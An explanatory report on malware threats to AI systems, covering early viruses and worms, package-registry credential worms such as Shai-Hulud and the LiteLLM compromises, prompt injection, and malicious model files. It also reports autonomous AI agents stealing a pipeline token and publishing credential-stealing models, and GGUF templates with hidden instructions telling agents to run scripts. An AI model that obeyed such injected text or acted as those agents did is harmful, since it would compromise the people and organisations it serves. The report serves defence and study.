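# Protecting AI systems against malware as a foundation of economic security

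## What is malware, and what can it infect in an AI system?

Malware (malicious software) is software, or a set of instructions that a machine will act on, meant to harm or exploit the system that runs it. AI systems are vulnerable to malware for the same reason as payroll systems and hospital databases, because they consist mostly of ordinary software. A trained model sits inside programs that load it, feed it text and act on its output. AI systems also have a distinct weakness, which is that a model may treat a sentence in an e-mail as an instruction. In the 1980s, researchers working on university machines and office PCs identified the main kinds of malware and the limits of any defence against them, and their results still apply.

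### Viruses, worms and Trojans

A virus is malware that copies itself by attaching to other programs or files and spreads when someone runs them. Fred Cohen built one as an experiment in November 1983. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) describes how he put it at the front of a new program for drawing diagrams of a Unix system and offered the program to other users on the system's bulletin board. He carried out each infection by hand to keep the virus under control. In all five trials he had full access rights to the machine within an hour, and once in under five minutes. The virus spread even to users who knew about the experiment.

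Viruses soon spread outside the laboratory. *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the US General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes several early cases. The "Lehigh" virus, found at Lehigh University in 1987, infected the operating systems of PCs and copied itself onto diskettes. Once it had copied itself onto four, it destroyed the computer's file system. The code that did this was the virus's payload, the part of malware that does the harm rather than the part that spreads it.

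A worm copies itself from system to system without needing a host file. Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released the most famous one on the evening of 2 November 1988. According to the GAO, the first reports came in at nine o'clock, and by early morning the worm was on thousands of computers. It got in through flaws in two common network programs, one for mail and one for looking up other users. It also spread between machines on local networks that admitted one another without a password, and it guessed passwords where they were required. According to *The Helminthiasis of the Internet* (Reynolds, 1989), it tried the user's name, the name doubled and the surname backwards, then a list of 432 likely words. Passwords, keys and tokens are credentials, which prove to a system that their holder may act, so once the worm had guessed a user's password, the system treated it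 as that user.

Teams at Berkeley and MIT took the Morris worm apart and circulated repairs, and most machines were clean within two or three days. The worm had no destructive payload and altered no files, but it wasted computing and staff time. Nobody knows how large the losses were. According to the GAO, the usual figure of 6,000 infected machines comes from an MIT estimate that a tenth of its own computers had the worm, which someone then scaled up to the whole Internet. A Harvard researcher who asked around estimated that 1,000 to 3,000 machines were infected and that losses were between $100,000 and $10 million.

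The GAO calls the program a virus, following popular usage, but Reynolds insists on "worm". The difference matters in practice because a worm can spread across a network without any human action, while a virus spreads only when someone runs the infected program.

A Trojan is something that looks useful but hides a harmful function; it need not copy itself. In December 1989 someone mailed diskettes from London to computer users in Europe, Africa and elsewhere; Scotland Yard put the number at 10,000 or more, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AIDS Data Disk Has PC-Damaging Virus*. The disk contained a working questionnaire on the user's risk of catching AIDS, but its installer also hid a counter on the machine. After about 90 restarts, the program scrambled the names of the files, hid them, and displayed a demand to renew the software's "lease". The invoice gave a post office box in Panama.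 Police at first spoke of destroyed information on thousands of computers, but Jim Bates, who analyzed the program for Virus Bulletin (1990), found that it changed only the file names and left the contents intact. He wrote a program to restore the names. Scanners that looked for known viruses missed the Trojan, but software that compared a machine's files with an earlier record of them detected it.

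All of these programs act with the rights of whoever runs them, which *An Overview of Computer Viruses in a Research Environment* (Bishop, 1991) calls a key point about malicious code. An operating system cannot tell which actions the user intended. That is why Cohen could take over a machine while deliberately avoiding any use of programming mistakes, as long as people ran one another's programs.

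### What a virus scanner cannot do

The obvious defence is to inspect each program before running it. Cohen proved that no inspection can be perfect, and the argument is short.

1. Suppose someone has written a detector, D, which takes any program and always answers correctly, either "virus" or "not a virus".
2. Write a program P that begins by running D on P itself.
3. If the answer is "virus", P does nothing. If the answer is "not a virus", P infects another program.
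4. When D answers "virus", P infects nothing and so is not a virus. When D answers "not a virus", P is one. D is wrong about P either way, so there can be no such detector.

Evans reaches the same conclusion in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (2017), using Alan Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Evans adds that similar arguments apply to any interesting behaviour of programs, so the same limit applies to detecting worms and Trojans.

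The theorem rules out a detector that is right about every possible program, but it leaves open one that is right about nearly all the programs people encounter. A scanner could catch every virus by flagging every program, or avoid all false alarms by flagging none, so the companies that sell scanners pick a point in between. A known virus is often easy to find. Cohen's sample began with the line 1234567, and a check for that line would stop it until an attacker changed a digit. In theory, though, no program can pick out some self-rewriting viruses, even known ones, without also flagging harmless programs. Evans also points out that real computers have finite memory, so in principle one could settle the question by simulating every state. But a machine with 16 kilobytes of memory has 2 to the power of 131,072 possible states, which is far too many to simulate.

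The more useful loophole is to limit a program without deciding whether it is malicious. In Evans's example, a suspicious program runs as usual, but the system saves its file changes to a temporary copy and then discards that copy. This is the idea behind a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. However, useful programs also need to make lasting changes. A more selective monitor would allow some changes and block others. Evans sees no theoretical reason why it could not be perfect, provided that someone can define malicious behaviour precisely, but that is hard to do. Cohen gives the example of a compiler, the tool that turns source code into a working program. When a compiler compiles its own next version, it is doing legitimate work, but it also alters a program to include an evolved copy of itself, which is exactly what a virus does.

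Cohen concluded that isolation was the only provably safe policy, but that hardly anyone would accept it because it means doing without other people's work. AI development depends on such work at almost every step.

### One AI product, from data to agent

Suppose an insurer builds an AI assistant that reads claims, answers customers' emails and pays smaller claims by itself. Official guidance from New Zealand's cyber security agency, NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), divides such a system into data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and third-party services. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on supply chain risks and mitigations for artificial intelligence* records that agencies from eight countries, including the United States, Japan and Britain, back the guidance. An earlier version, the Australian Signals Directorate's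 *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025), warns that an attacker could see the training data, make the system work badly, or run malicious code on the victim's machines. Running code is the most valuable of these to an attacker because it can often achieve the other two.

The insurer starts with training data, perhaps its old claims and a lot of web text. Training turns the data into weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. An attacker who slips examples into the data may be able to teach the model a backdoor, which here means a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger switches on. For example, the model might approve any claim that contains a certain odd phrase. *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (2019), from Harvard's Belfer Center, a policy institute, stresses that such a flaw is not a programming mistake. The learning process worked as designed, but on bad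 data, so there is no faulty line of code to correct.

Malware can also arrive in packages, which are reusable pieces of software that other programs install and depend on. The insurer's engineers write only a small part of their product and take the rest from registries, which are public stores such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Each package may bring in dozens more. A malicious package is a Trojan that runs with the engineer's rights. On an engineer's laptop, the attacker mainly wants credentials, which give access to the company's cloud servers, its source code, and sometimes the registry itself. Malware that uses registry credentials to publish infected versions of the victim's own packages is a worm. An attack that reaches its victims through a supplier's product is called a supply-chain attack.

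The insurer's build pipeline, the automated system that tests, assembles and publishes its software, is an even better place to hide malware. Malware there can end up in every copy of the product without appearing in the source code. According to Bishop, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, rigged a compiler to add a secret password to the login program whenever it compiled that program, and to add the same trick to any new compiler it built. He then restored the original source code, so anyone who read it would have found nothing wrong.

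A trained model's weights are stored in a model file. Many companies download a model that someone else trained and adapt it. Pickle, a Python file format long used to store weights, can run code when a file is opened, even though the weights themselves are only numbers. An attacker who plants a malicious pickle file can run code on every machine that loads it.

A server then loads the model and answers requests. Flaws in the serving software can let an intruder in from the network, much as flaws in the mail program did in 1988. At the insurer, the intruder could read customers' claims as they arrived, steal the model's weights, or use the expensive processors for other work.

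The last component is the agent, an AI model that takes actions through tools such as a command line, a browser or e-mail. The insurer may extend it with skills, which are add-on packages of instructions and code that give it new abilities, and a skill can be a Trojan like any other package. Anyone who controls the agent can do whatever the insurer has authorized it to do, which here means paying out money and writing to every customer in the company's name.

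### When data acts as code

Several of these stages share a weakness because a machine can treat the contents of a model file or an e-mail as instructions, even though people think of both as data. Cohen denied that there was any fundamental distinction between data and programs, writing that information "only has meaning in its interpretation". For example, software that opens a pickle file interprets its bytes as commands, although the person who downloaded it regards them as data.

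Programmers have mostly coped by keeping instructions and data apart in practice. Databases are the standard example. In an attack called SQL injection, someone types a database command into a web form where a name should go, and a poorly written website passes it to the database, which runs it. The well-known fix is to send the website's own command and the name separately, so that the database never runs the name as a command.

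Language models do not separate instructions from data. A prompt injection is text that someone places where a model will read it, written so that the model obeys it as an instruction. The Record, a cyber security news site, gives an example from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in which a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve the candidate, and a recruitment system follows the line instead of treating it as part of the CV. The model receives the operator's instructions and the applicant's CV as one stream of tokens, the fragments of text that it processes. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the agency as saying that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'".

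Developers try to detect injected instructions, or train models to tell instructions from data. The NCSC expects these measures to help but never to solve the problem completely. Its *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (December 2025) calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program with privileges that someone without them tricks into acting on their behalf. Bishop described much the same problem in operating systems in 1991, but his attacker had to supply a program, and now a paragraph of English may be enough. The NCSC advises limiting the damage a confused model can cause and, where the remaining risk is still too great, perhaps not using a model at all. Its view that the problem can't be completely solved is a judgement about how language models work, not a proof like Cohen's, and a different design could overturn it.

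The definition of malware therefore has to include instructions as well as software. Text can even spread by itself. Schneier's *LLM Prompt Injection Worm* (2024) reports on an experimental worm, Morris II, made of prompts that AI e-mail assistants copied and passed on.

### Infected AI and economic security

Malware that infects AI systems differs from malware that people write with AI's help. A criminal who asks a model for an ordinary virus is using AI as a tool, as is an intruder who sets an agent to break into a company's network, and the victim in either case may own no AI. In an infection, the AI system is the first victim, though a hijacked agent may then attack others. Not every attack on an AI system is an infection. In the Belfer Center's best-known example, a few pieces of tape make a self-driving car misread a stop sign, but the tape gives the car no instructions to carry out.

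The Belfer Center warned in 2019 that weaknesses in AI were on course to damage countries' economic, military and social security. Economic security is a country's ability to keep its essential production, finance and technology working and protected from hostile disruption or theft. The claim at issue is that no country can have it while its AI systems are open to infection. Here "open" has to describe something that differs between countries and that money or law could change, such as how easily malware gets in and how much essential work stops before somebody removes it. If "open" meant only that some malware might get past every check, no country would have had economic security since computers came into general use, because Cohen's theorem makes that true of any computer that runs other people's programs.

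## How do worms spread through the software packages AI is built on?

When an engineer at the insurer installs a package by name, the installation tool usually fetches the newest version from the registry, along with any other packages that version needs. Nobody reads the code first. The insurer is trusting everyone with a credential to publish any of those packages, possibly hundreds of strangers. Since September 2025, a series of worms has spread by stealing such credentials.

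### The credential-theft loop

The worms differ in detail but share a cycle.

1. An attacker who holds the publishing credential for one package releases a new version with malware inside.
2. Developers' laptops and build pipelines install that version. The malware runs during installation, or later when a program loads the package.
3. The malware searches the machine for credentials and sends them to the attacker.
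4. If it finds a registry credential, it looks up which packages that credential can publish.
5. It adds itself to each of those packages, raises the version number and publishes the result. Other machines install the new versions, and the cycle resumes at step 2.

One worm kept each package's original description page so that the new version would look normal, according to Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026). Most malware on PyPI is uploaded as a brand-new package, often with a name one typo away from a popular one. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) stresses that the new kind of malware is inside packages people already use, so a developer who types the right name still gets it.

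A package worm spreads using stolen credentials, which the registry accepts as if the owner were using them. It therefore doesn't need flaws in network programs or a guessable password, as the Morris worm did. It does have to wait for someone to install the package, but the wait is short because build pipelines install packages automatically many times a day.

People can also carry out steps 4 and 5 by hand. PyPI describes attackers who steal tokens from developers' machines, use them to infect more packages, and continue as long as they keep getting new credentials. This is not strictly a worm, since a person picks the next target, but the same calculation determines whether it grows or shrinks.

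### When the loop grows and when it dies out

Epidemiologists describe an outbreak by its reproduction number, R, the average number of new cases that each case causes. For a package worm, R is the average number of further packages that each theft gives the worm access to, multiplied by the chance that each of those packages leads to a new theft. If R is 2, one theft leads on average to two more, and those two lead to four.

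Suppose each theft opens 20 packages, and each package has a 0.1 chance of leading to another theft. The figure of 20 is realistic, since the security company Invicti reports that the first of these worms infected up to 20 of a maintainer's packages. Each theft then leads to an average of 20 × 0.1 = 2 more, so R is 2. The next five generations contain 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 thefts, for a total of 63 including the first. If each generation takes three hours, the worm reaches that total in 15 hours.

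These are averages, and a worm can still die out by chance. In this example, the first theft leads to no others about 12% of the time (0.9 to the power of 20), and the chain eventually dies out on its own in about 18% of cases. An attacker who starts with three unconnected credentials reduces that 18% chance to under 1%.

When R is below 1, each theft leads on average to less than one more, and the worm dies out however many credentials the attacker starts with. In the example, R falls below 1 if a theft opens fewer than 10 packages or if the chance falls below 0.05. Whenever R is below 1, the expected total number of thefts is 1/(1 − R), which is two when R is 0.5 and ten when R is 0.9. Cohen's theorem rules out a perfect scanner, but defenders can stop a worm without one by keeping R below 1.

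Developers can reduce the first factor by keeping fewer publishing credentials where malware can find them. PyPI recommends replacing long-lived tokens with "Trusted Publishers", where the registry gives a build pipeline a short-lived token. If three in four thefts then yielded no publishing credential, the average theft in the example would give the malware access to 5 packages instead of 20, and R would fall to 0.5. The pipeline is the weak point, because malware running inside it can publish packages with its permissions.

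The second factor depends mostly on how many machines install a bad version before the registry removes it. PyPI recommends lock files, which record the exact version and a checksum of every package. It also recommends "cooldowns", which make the installation tool ignore any version less than, say, three days old. Registries have usually removed bad versions of well-known packages within hours. If cooldowns halved the chance in the example to 0.05, R would be 1, and any further reduction would make the worm die out.

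Cooldowns also delay security fixes, so PyPI advises developers to let those through. A harder problem is that somebody still has to notice the malware during the wait. PyPI relies on researchers who scan new releases and may well find it. But in the best-known case of 2026, engineers found the malware only because a bug in it crashed their machines, according to SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026). If all of them had used a three-day cooldown, the crash would have happened three days later.

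The formula is a simplification. One infected version of a very popular package can lead to many thefts, in which case the second factor is an average that may exceed 1 rather than a chance. A worm also gradually runs out of new packages as the credentials it steals begin to overlap. The published counts list infected packages without recording which theft led to which, so nobody can read R directly from them.

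### Shai-Hulud, September to November 2025

The first of these worms, Shai-Hulud, appeared on npm in September 2025. It used each victim's token for GitHub, where many developers keep their code, to create a public repository (a project folder) and upload the stolen secrets there. According to Invicti, it also added an automated task to victims' projects that sent out secrets whenever the code changed. On 23 September, CISA, the US cyber security agency, reported in an alert that the worm had affected more than 500 npm packages.

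A larger wave followed in November. Brian Fox of the software company Sonatype told Assured Intelligence (2025) that Shai-Hulud "turns every compromised package into a launchpad for the next".

Estimates of the size of the November wave differ. CyberScoop's *Shai-Hulud worm returns stronger and more automated than ever before* reports almost 500 packages and more than 26,000 exposed GitHub repositories in less than a day. Patrick Münch of the security company Mondoo gave Assured Intelligence a range of 500 to 621 packages, with over 25,000 repositories and 14,000 secrets. IT Pro's *Shai-Hulud malware is back with a vengeance* reports over 700 packages but only 19,000 repositories. Counting at different times would explain some of the difference, but a later count should be higher for both packages and repositories, so the sources probably also used different criteria for what to include.

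Münch added that the packages had 132 million monthly downloads. Almost every report of this kind includes a similar figure, which measures how popular the packages normally are rather than how many people downloaded an infected version. Infected versions are usually available for only a few hours.

### Trivy and LiteLLM, March 2026

The next big campaign began with Trivy, a security tool from Aqua Security that scans software for known flaws. Many companies run it inside their build pipelines, where it can read credentials. SOCRadar traces the break-in to late February 2026, when an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw exploited a badly configured task in Trivy's GitHub project and stole a privileged token. Aqua replaced its credentials, but not all at once, and the attacker kept some access.

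A criminal group called TeamPCP used that access on 19 March. It published a malicious version of Trivy and redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on the add-on that runs Trivy in GitHub pipelines. Because these labels can be moved, a pipeline set to use an old, trusted version received the new malicious code.

By the next day the group was using stolen tokens to spread a worm on npm. Datadog lists 28 infected packages from one publisher, 16 from a second and one each from three more. As few as five thefts could therefore account for all 47, and a long list of infected packages may reflect carelessness at only a few organisations. On 22 March the same infrastructure served a script that checked a machine's time zone and language settings, then erased the files on Iranian systems and installed a backdoor on others. On 23 March TeamPCP reached the tools of Checkmarx, another security company.

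On 24 March it reached LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that lets an application use models from many providers through a single interface. LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy in their pipeline without locking it to a specific version. The attackers obtained a PyPI publishing token and released two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. The first ran its malware when an application used the gateway, and the second ran it whenever Python started, even if no program on the machine used LiteLLM. Many people who had never heard of LiteLLM were at risk, because frameworks for building agents, such as CrewAI and OpenHands, install it automatically. Three days later TeamPCP put credential-stealing malware into Telnyx, a Python package for telephone services.

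The accounts disagree on how long the bad LiteLLM versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC. NHS Digital (2026), the technology body of England's health service, reports that PyPI quarantined them at 13:38, 2 hours and 59 minutes later. PyPI gives a figure of 2 hours and 32 minutes.

The download counts help to show how long the malicious versions were available. PyPI recorded over 119,000 downloads of them, whereas InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) gives over 40,000. People normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, including those who ask for an older version. To reach 119,000 in 40 minutes, they would have had to install the malicious versions alone at nearly 3,000 a minute. Over 152 minutes, the usual rate comes to about 258,000 installs. The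 119,000 downloads are 46% of that, which fits PyPI's conclusion that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM's users take the newest version. Because PyPI's figures are consistent and it runs the registry, roughly two and a half hours is the best estimate. LiteLLM advises users to treat any installation up to 16:00 that day as suspect.

### What the August figures count

In August 2026, reports spread that the LiteLLM attack had hit 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines. *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, repeats both claims.

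The numbers come from CloudSEK, a threat intelligence company that obtained a collection of files the attackers had captured. SecurityWeek quotes CloudSEK's warning that they "describe reconstructed exposure" and do not prove that every listed organisation was compromised. CloudSEK also told The Hacker News (2026) that the 434,000 figure is a count of captured files and data transfers, not distinct pipelines. One file corresponds roughly to one run of one job, and a busy pipeline runs many times a day. The data include 5,642 runs from the telecoms company Orange alone.

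A second company, Hudson Rock, obtained the stolen archive independently and reported in *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026) that it contains 433,909 files. The company tied 118,829 records of pipeline runs to 2,488 corporate domains. The domain count supports the number of organisations, but only about 27% of the files led to a named company.

Most of the 2,188 organisations in the records SOCRadar examined lost data through the Trivy scanner, not LiteLLM. Of these organisations, 2,085 (95%) appear in the records before 24 March, when the malicious LiteLLM versions came out. The earliest record dates from 18:05 UTC on 19 March, eighteen minutes after the malicious Trivy build. These dates contradict GitGuardian (2026), which sells tools for finding leaked credentials and attributed all the stolen data to the 40-minute LiteLLM compromise.

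The list of organisations also mixes serious exposures with trivial ones. It includes Volkswagen with high confidence, based on 2,242 pipeline runs, but shows no exposed secrets for the company. The list probably also leaves out many real victims. Hudson Rock found many files that contained working database passwords and cloud keys but nothing to identify the owner, so nobody can warn those companies. The attackers probably captured data from the pipelines of about 2,500 identifiable organisations and an unknown number of others.

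### From Mini Shai-Hulud to Tensorlake

Researchers at the security company Aikido found a new wave of worms on 11 May 2026 and named it Mini Shai-Hulud. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) on the Mistral AI attack, the second notice from the gateway's developers, reports over 170 infected npm packages and two on PyPI. One of the two was the official Python package of Mistral AI, the French model developer. The wave also reached the package of Guardrails AI, which makes software for checking what models produce, and TanStack, a family of web development packages. TanStack's own pipeline issued valid provenance records (signed statements of where software came from) for the infected versions. LiteLLM was not affected this time because it contacts Mistral's models directly over the web and does not install Mistral's package.

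On 4 August attackers took over the account behind keyv, a storage package that developers had downloaded over 600 million times in the previous month, and released a worm variant called ChainDrop. Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026) counts over 400 infected packages with a combined 1.3 billion monthly downloads. Muncaster's *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (2026) gives a similar number of packages but two billion downloads. Aikido found over 1,300 packages, according to TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*. Sonatype's *Mini Shai-Hulud npm Attack* (2026) counts 2,225 infected versions, which is compatible with either package count because a worm may publish several infected versions of one package. The gap between 400 and 1,300 packages is harder to explain.

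The Hacker News' *Shai-Hulud's Reach Just Grew to 469 Credential Locations. Here's What That Means* (2026) reports that GitGuardian's researchers also found ChainDrop looking for credentials in 469 places on a machine, up from 189 in earlier variants. The new places included the settings files of AI tools.

Smaller outbreaks followed. On 28 August, attackers published ten malicious versions, all with valid provenance, of a tool that generates code for web applications, according to Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026). In early September, Aikido found an old Shai-Hulud payload in four new npm releases after it had been absent for 111 days. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Is Shai-Hulud back?* that the payload got past npm's malware scanning even though researchers had already documented it.

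In October the worm reached Tensorlake, a company that provides cloud services and sandboxes for AI applications. According to The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026), someone added malicious files to the package's public source code on 7 October under a maintainer's name. A day later Tensorlake's own release process published them to npm as version 0.5.144. The malware collected cloud keys, cryptocurrency wallets and the settings of coding assistants such as Claude and Cursor. It then looked up what else the victim could publish and released infected versions with provenance records attached. It also set a trap that probably destroys data if the victim cancels a stolen token. Only one version of one package was compromised, and npm no longer offers it.

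Two weeks later attackers compromised LiteLLM again, this time without a worm. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces the attack to an ordinary oversight. On 27 May a LiteLLM developer accidentally published the master key to an internal tool for running agents. The team removed the file and noted that it had to cancel the key, but never did. On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter the tool and found a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. The attacker then stole two engineers' tokens, using one to start a release and the other to approve it. Normally a release needs approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, but the company had relaxed that rule the same week to get fixes out faster. Wang acknowledges that the attacker could have used the owner's token to switch the rule off anyway.

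LiteLLM version 1.107.0 appeared on PyPI on 21 October at about 11:40 UTC, and PyPI froze it at 13:23. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites an estimate by Wiz, a cloud security company, of about 49,000 downloads. LiteLLM had rebuilt its pipeline with isolated environments and stricter checks after the March attack. GitGuardian notes that no source connects the two attacks.

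### Why AI packages attract thieves

A gateway such as LiteLLM has to hold a key for every model provider it connects to, and it often holds cloud and database credentials too. The October malware queried the gateway's database, where those keys are stored.

A thief can easily use stolen keys to AI models to run expensive models at a company's expense, and may be able to read what the company sends to them. In October, within about four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud logins to see which AI models each account could reach. Wang reports that the same attacker looked mainly for keys to model providers inside LiteLLM's own systems.

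The March campaign is weaker evidence that attackers target AI deliberately. The security company Trend Micro's phrase "high-value collateral" suggests that TeamPCP came upon AI keys while stealing everything else. SOCRadar's breakdown also suggests this, with OpenAI keys found at 157 of the 2,188 organisations (about 7%) and Amazon cloud keys at 321. The package behind the biggest wave of the summer, keyv, is not specific to AI. These worms infected AI companies largely because those companies build on the same packages as everyone else. A government that protected only packages with "AI" in the description would leave most of the routes into AI systems unprotected.

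### From infected packages to damaged organisations

An infected package does harm only after a machine installs it and the thief uses the data the malware collects, so the counts shrink at each step. In the March campaign, LiteLLM was downloaded over 119,000 times, the malware captured data from about 2,500 organisations (mostly through Trivy), and damage has been confirmed at only a few organisations.

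Checkmarx says the attackers used credentials from the Trivy attack to enter its GitHub repositories and publish malicious software. CERT-EU, the cyber security service of the EU institutions, concluded with high confidence that the Trivy attack led to the compromise of a European Commission cloud account, from which the intruders took about 91.7 gigabytes of compressed data. Mercor, an AI recruiting company, confirmed that the malicious LiteLLM versions affected it. SOCRadar reports that the security company Sophos confirmed at least one ransomware attack that used credentials from TeamPCP. Hudson Rock believes the stolen data also explains other recent ransomware cases, but it infers this from what the attackers probably had, which is weaker evidence than tracing how the credentials were used.

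The list may be short because attackers can exploit only a fraction of what they steal, or because companies rarely announce such incidents. It may also be too early to tell. SOCRadar found a broker selling over 150 gigabytes of the campaign's data on Telegram, and on 2 July the FBI warned that criminals would probably use the credentials long after the original thefts. LiteLLM's master key, for example, still worked in the October break-in, 136 days after it was exposed in May.

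## Can malware arrive in a model file or through a model server?

Besides ordinary packages, the insurer's engineers download a trained model, most likely from Hugging Face, the largest public store of models, and run it on a server that answers requests over a network. Attackers have tried to get in through both the file and the server, and the evidence so far suggests they have gained much more from servers.

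### Why opening a pickle file can run code

A program needs both the weights and a description of how they fit together, such as how many layers the model has and what each one does. Pickle handles this by storing instructions for rebuilding the whole object in memory. When someone opens the file, a small interpreter inside Python carries out the instructions in order.

Most of the instructions are harmless, such as adding a number to a list. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies three kinds that can do damage: those that import a function from a Python library on the machine, those that call a function with arguments supplied by the file, and those that change an existing object. A legitimate model file imports a function for rebuilding tables of numbers and calls it on the weights. The interpreter does not distinguish this from a malicious file that imports the function for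 passing commands to the operating system and calls it on a command the attacker has chosen.

Like Cohen's virus, the command in the model file doesn't need a programming mistake to work, and it runs with the victim's permissions, often while the model is still loading. The rest of the file can contain a working model, so the victim may not notice anything.

Pickle remains common despite years of warnings. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories that appeared between July 2025 and June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found 9,544 pickle-based files in 929 of the repositories (9.3%). OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM all publish such files, and people download the most popular one 7.2 million times a month. These files are not malicious, but they are risky because their format can carry malware, so anyone who took over a publisher's account could replace a good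 file with a malicious one.

### Formats that store only numbers

Hugging Face developed a safer format, safetensors, which holds tables of numbers and a short header giving each table's name, shape and position. The loader copies the numbers into memory. The format provides no way to specify a function call, so an attacker has nothing to misuse at that step. However, the program opening the file must already know the model's structure. GGUF, the usual format for running language models on one's own computer, also stores weights as plain data.

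Engineers can load models that still need pickle with a restricted loader, which blocks any function not on an approved list. PyTorch, a popular library for building models, has a "weights-only" mode that works this way. PickleBall, which Kellas and colleagues presented at a peer-reviewed security conference in 2025, creates a separate list for each library by analysing the library's source code. It blocked all 84 malicious models in its test, but also 51 of 252 harmless ones. According to Qin and colleagues, the harmless models it blocked included 36 of the 51 models from YOLO, a family that finds objects in pictures, because these models rebuild some parts with functions that an attacker could also use.

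Like a sandbox, a restricted loader doesn't depend on identifying malicious files. Its weakness is that an engineer on a deadline may well turn the restriction off when a model won't load.

### What a safe format leaves open

A model on Hugging Face is a folder, and the weights are only part of it. Models with an unusual design often come with their own Python code, which the loading software runs if the user agrees to trust it. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a case that the security company JFrog found on 24 November. An AI agent had published a fake version of Meta's Llama model with code that stole credentials. The code ran before the loader read any weights, so insisting on the safetensors format for weights would not have helped. When the agent tested the model on its own machine, the code posted the agent's own keys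 to the internet. Five hours later the same account published another model, with no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog saw no sign of a real victim.

Users can refuse to run a model repository's custom code, but this protects them only if the loading software enforces the refusal. In July 2026, *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reported three flaws in Hugging Face's diffusers library that let a malicious repository run code anyway.

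Other formats store calculations as well as numbers. A model saved with TensorFlow, Google's library, contains a graph of operations, and some legitimate operations can read files or contact other machines. *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs* (Nabeel and Starov, 2025) warns that the scanners at model stores miss some abuse of these operations. Blocking the operations would break ordinary models that need them.

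GGUF files can carry a prompt injection because they usually include a chat template, a small program that turns the conversation into the exact text the model reads. In the common runtimes, the template can't reach the operating system, but it can add sentences that the user never sees. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models from two uploaders. Three of the models contained hidden instructions telling any agent with command-line access to download and run a script.

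The other two carried a Windows Trojan after the end of the weights, in a part of the file that no runtime reads. Nothing used it until 26 November, when the uploader changed the template so that the model would begin every answer with a command that unpacked the Trojan if the user ran it. Safetensors would have blocked the hidden Trojan, since its loader rejects a file with extra bytes, but not the template, which safetensors models keep in a separate file.

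The figure of "2400+ victims" is too high because it is based on 2,428 downloads, and one person can download a model several times. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) adds that copies of the two Trojan models downloaded before 26 November lack the trigger. Those two models account for 1,946 of the downloads, and the count ended on 27 November, so most of the copies probably contain a Trojan but nothing to start it. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, found one of the files still available from Ollama, another source of models, where it had 173 downloads.

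Attackers can also hide malware in a model's weights. *EvilModel*, a 2021 study that Düzgün cites, put it in the weights' least significant digits, where small changes hardly affect what the model does. A model with a billion weights could hold a gigabyte of hidden data if each weight had one byte to spare. Loading the model doesn't run the malware, so the attacker needs other code on the machine to reassemble and start it. Harmful behaviour that a model learns in training is a different problem because it needs no hidden program.

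### What researchers have found on Hugging Face

JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* reported about 100 malicious models in 2024. The count excluded false alarms, but JFrog noted that most "malicious" payloads on the site came from researchers and bug bounty hunters. One such model opened the calculator on a Mac. The model that worried JFrog most opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's machine that gives someone elsewhere access to its command line. The connection went to an address on a South Korean research network. JFrog connected a decoy machine full of fake secrets, but the connection closed after a day without anyone sending a command. JFrog suspected that researchers were behind this model too, though a working reverse shell to a real address goes well beyond a demonstration.

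In January 2025 ReversingLabs, another security company, reported two models on Hugging Face that opened reverse shells and that the site's scanner, PickleScan, had failed to flag. Their pickle instructions broke off with an error soon after the payload, and PickleScan couldn't properly examine a broken file. Python runs each instruction as it reads it, so the payload ran before Python reached the error. The files also used a type of compression that PyTorch's standard loading function can't open, which is one reason they looked like a test of the method rather than a finished attack. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours and changed the scanner.

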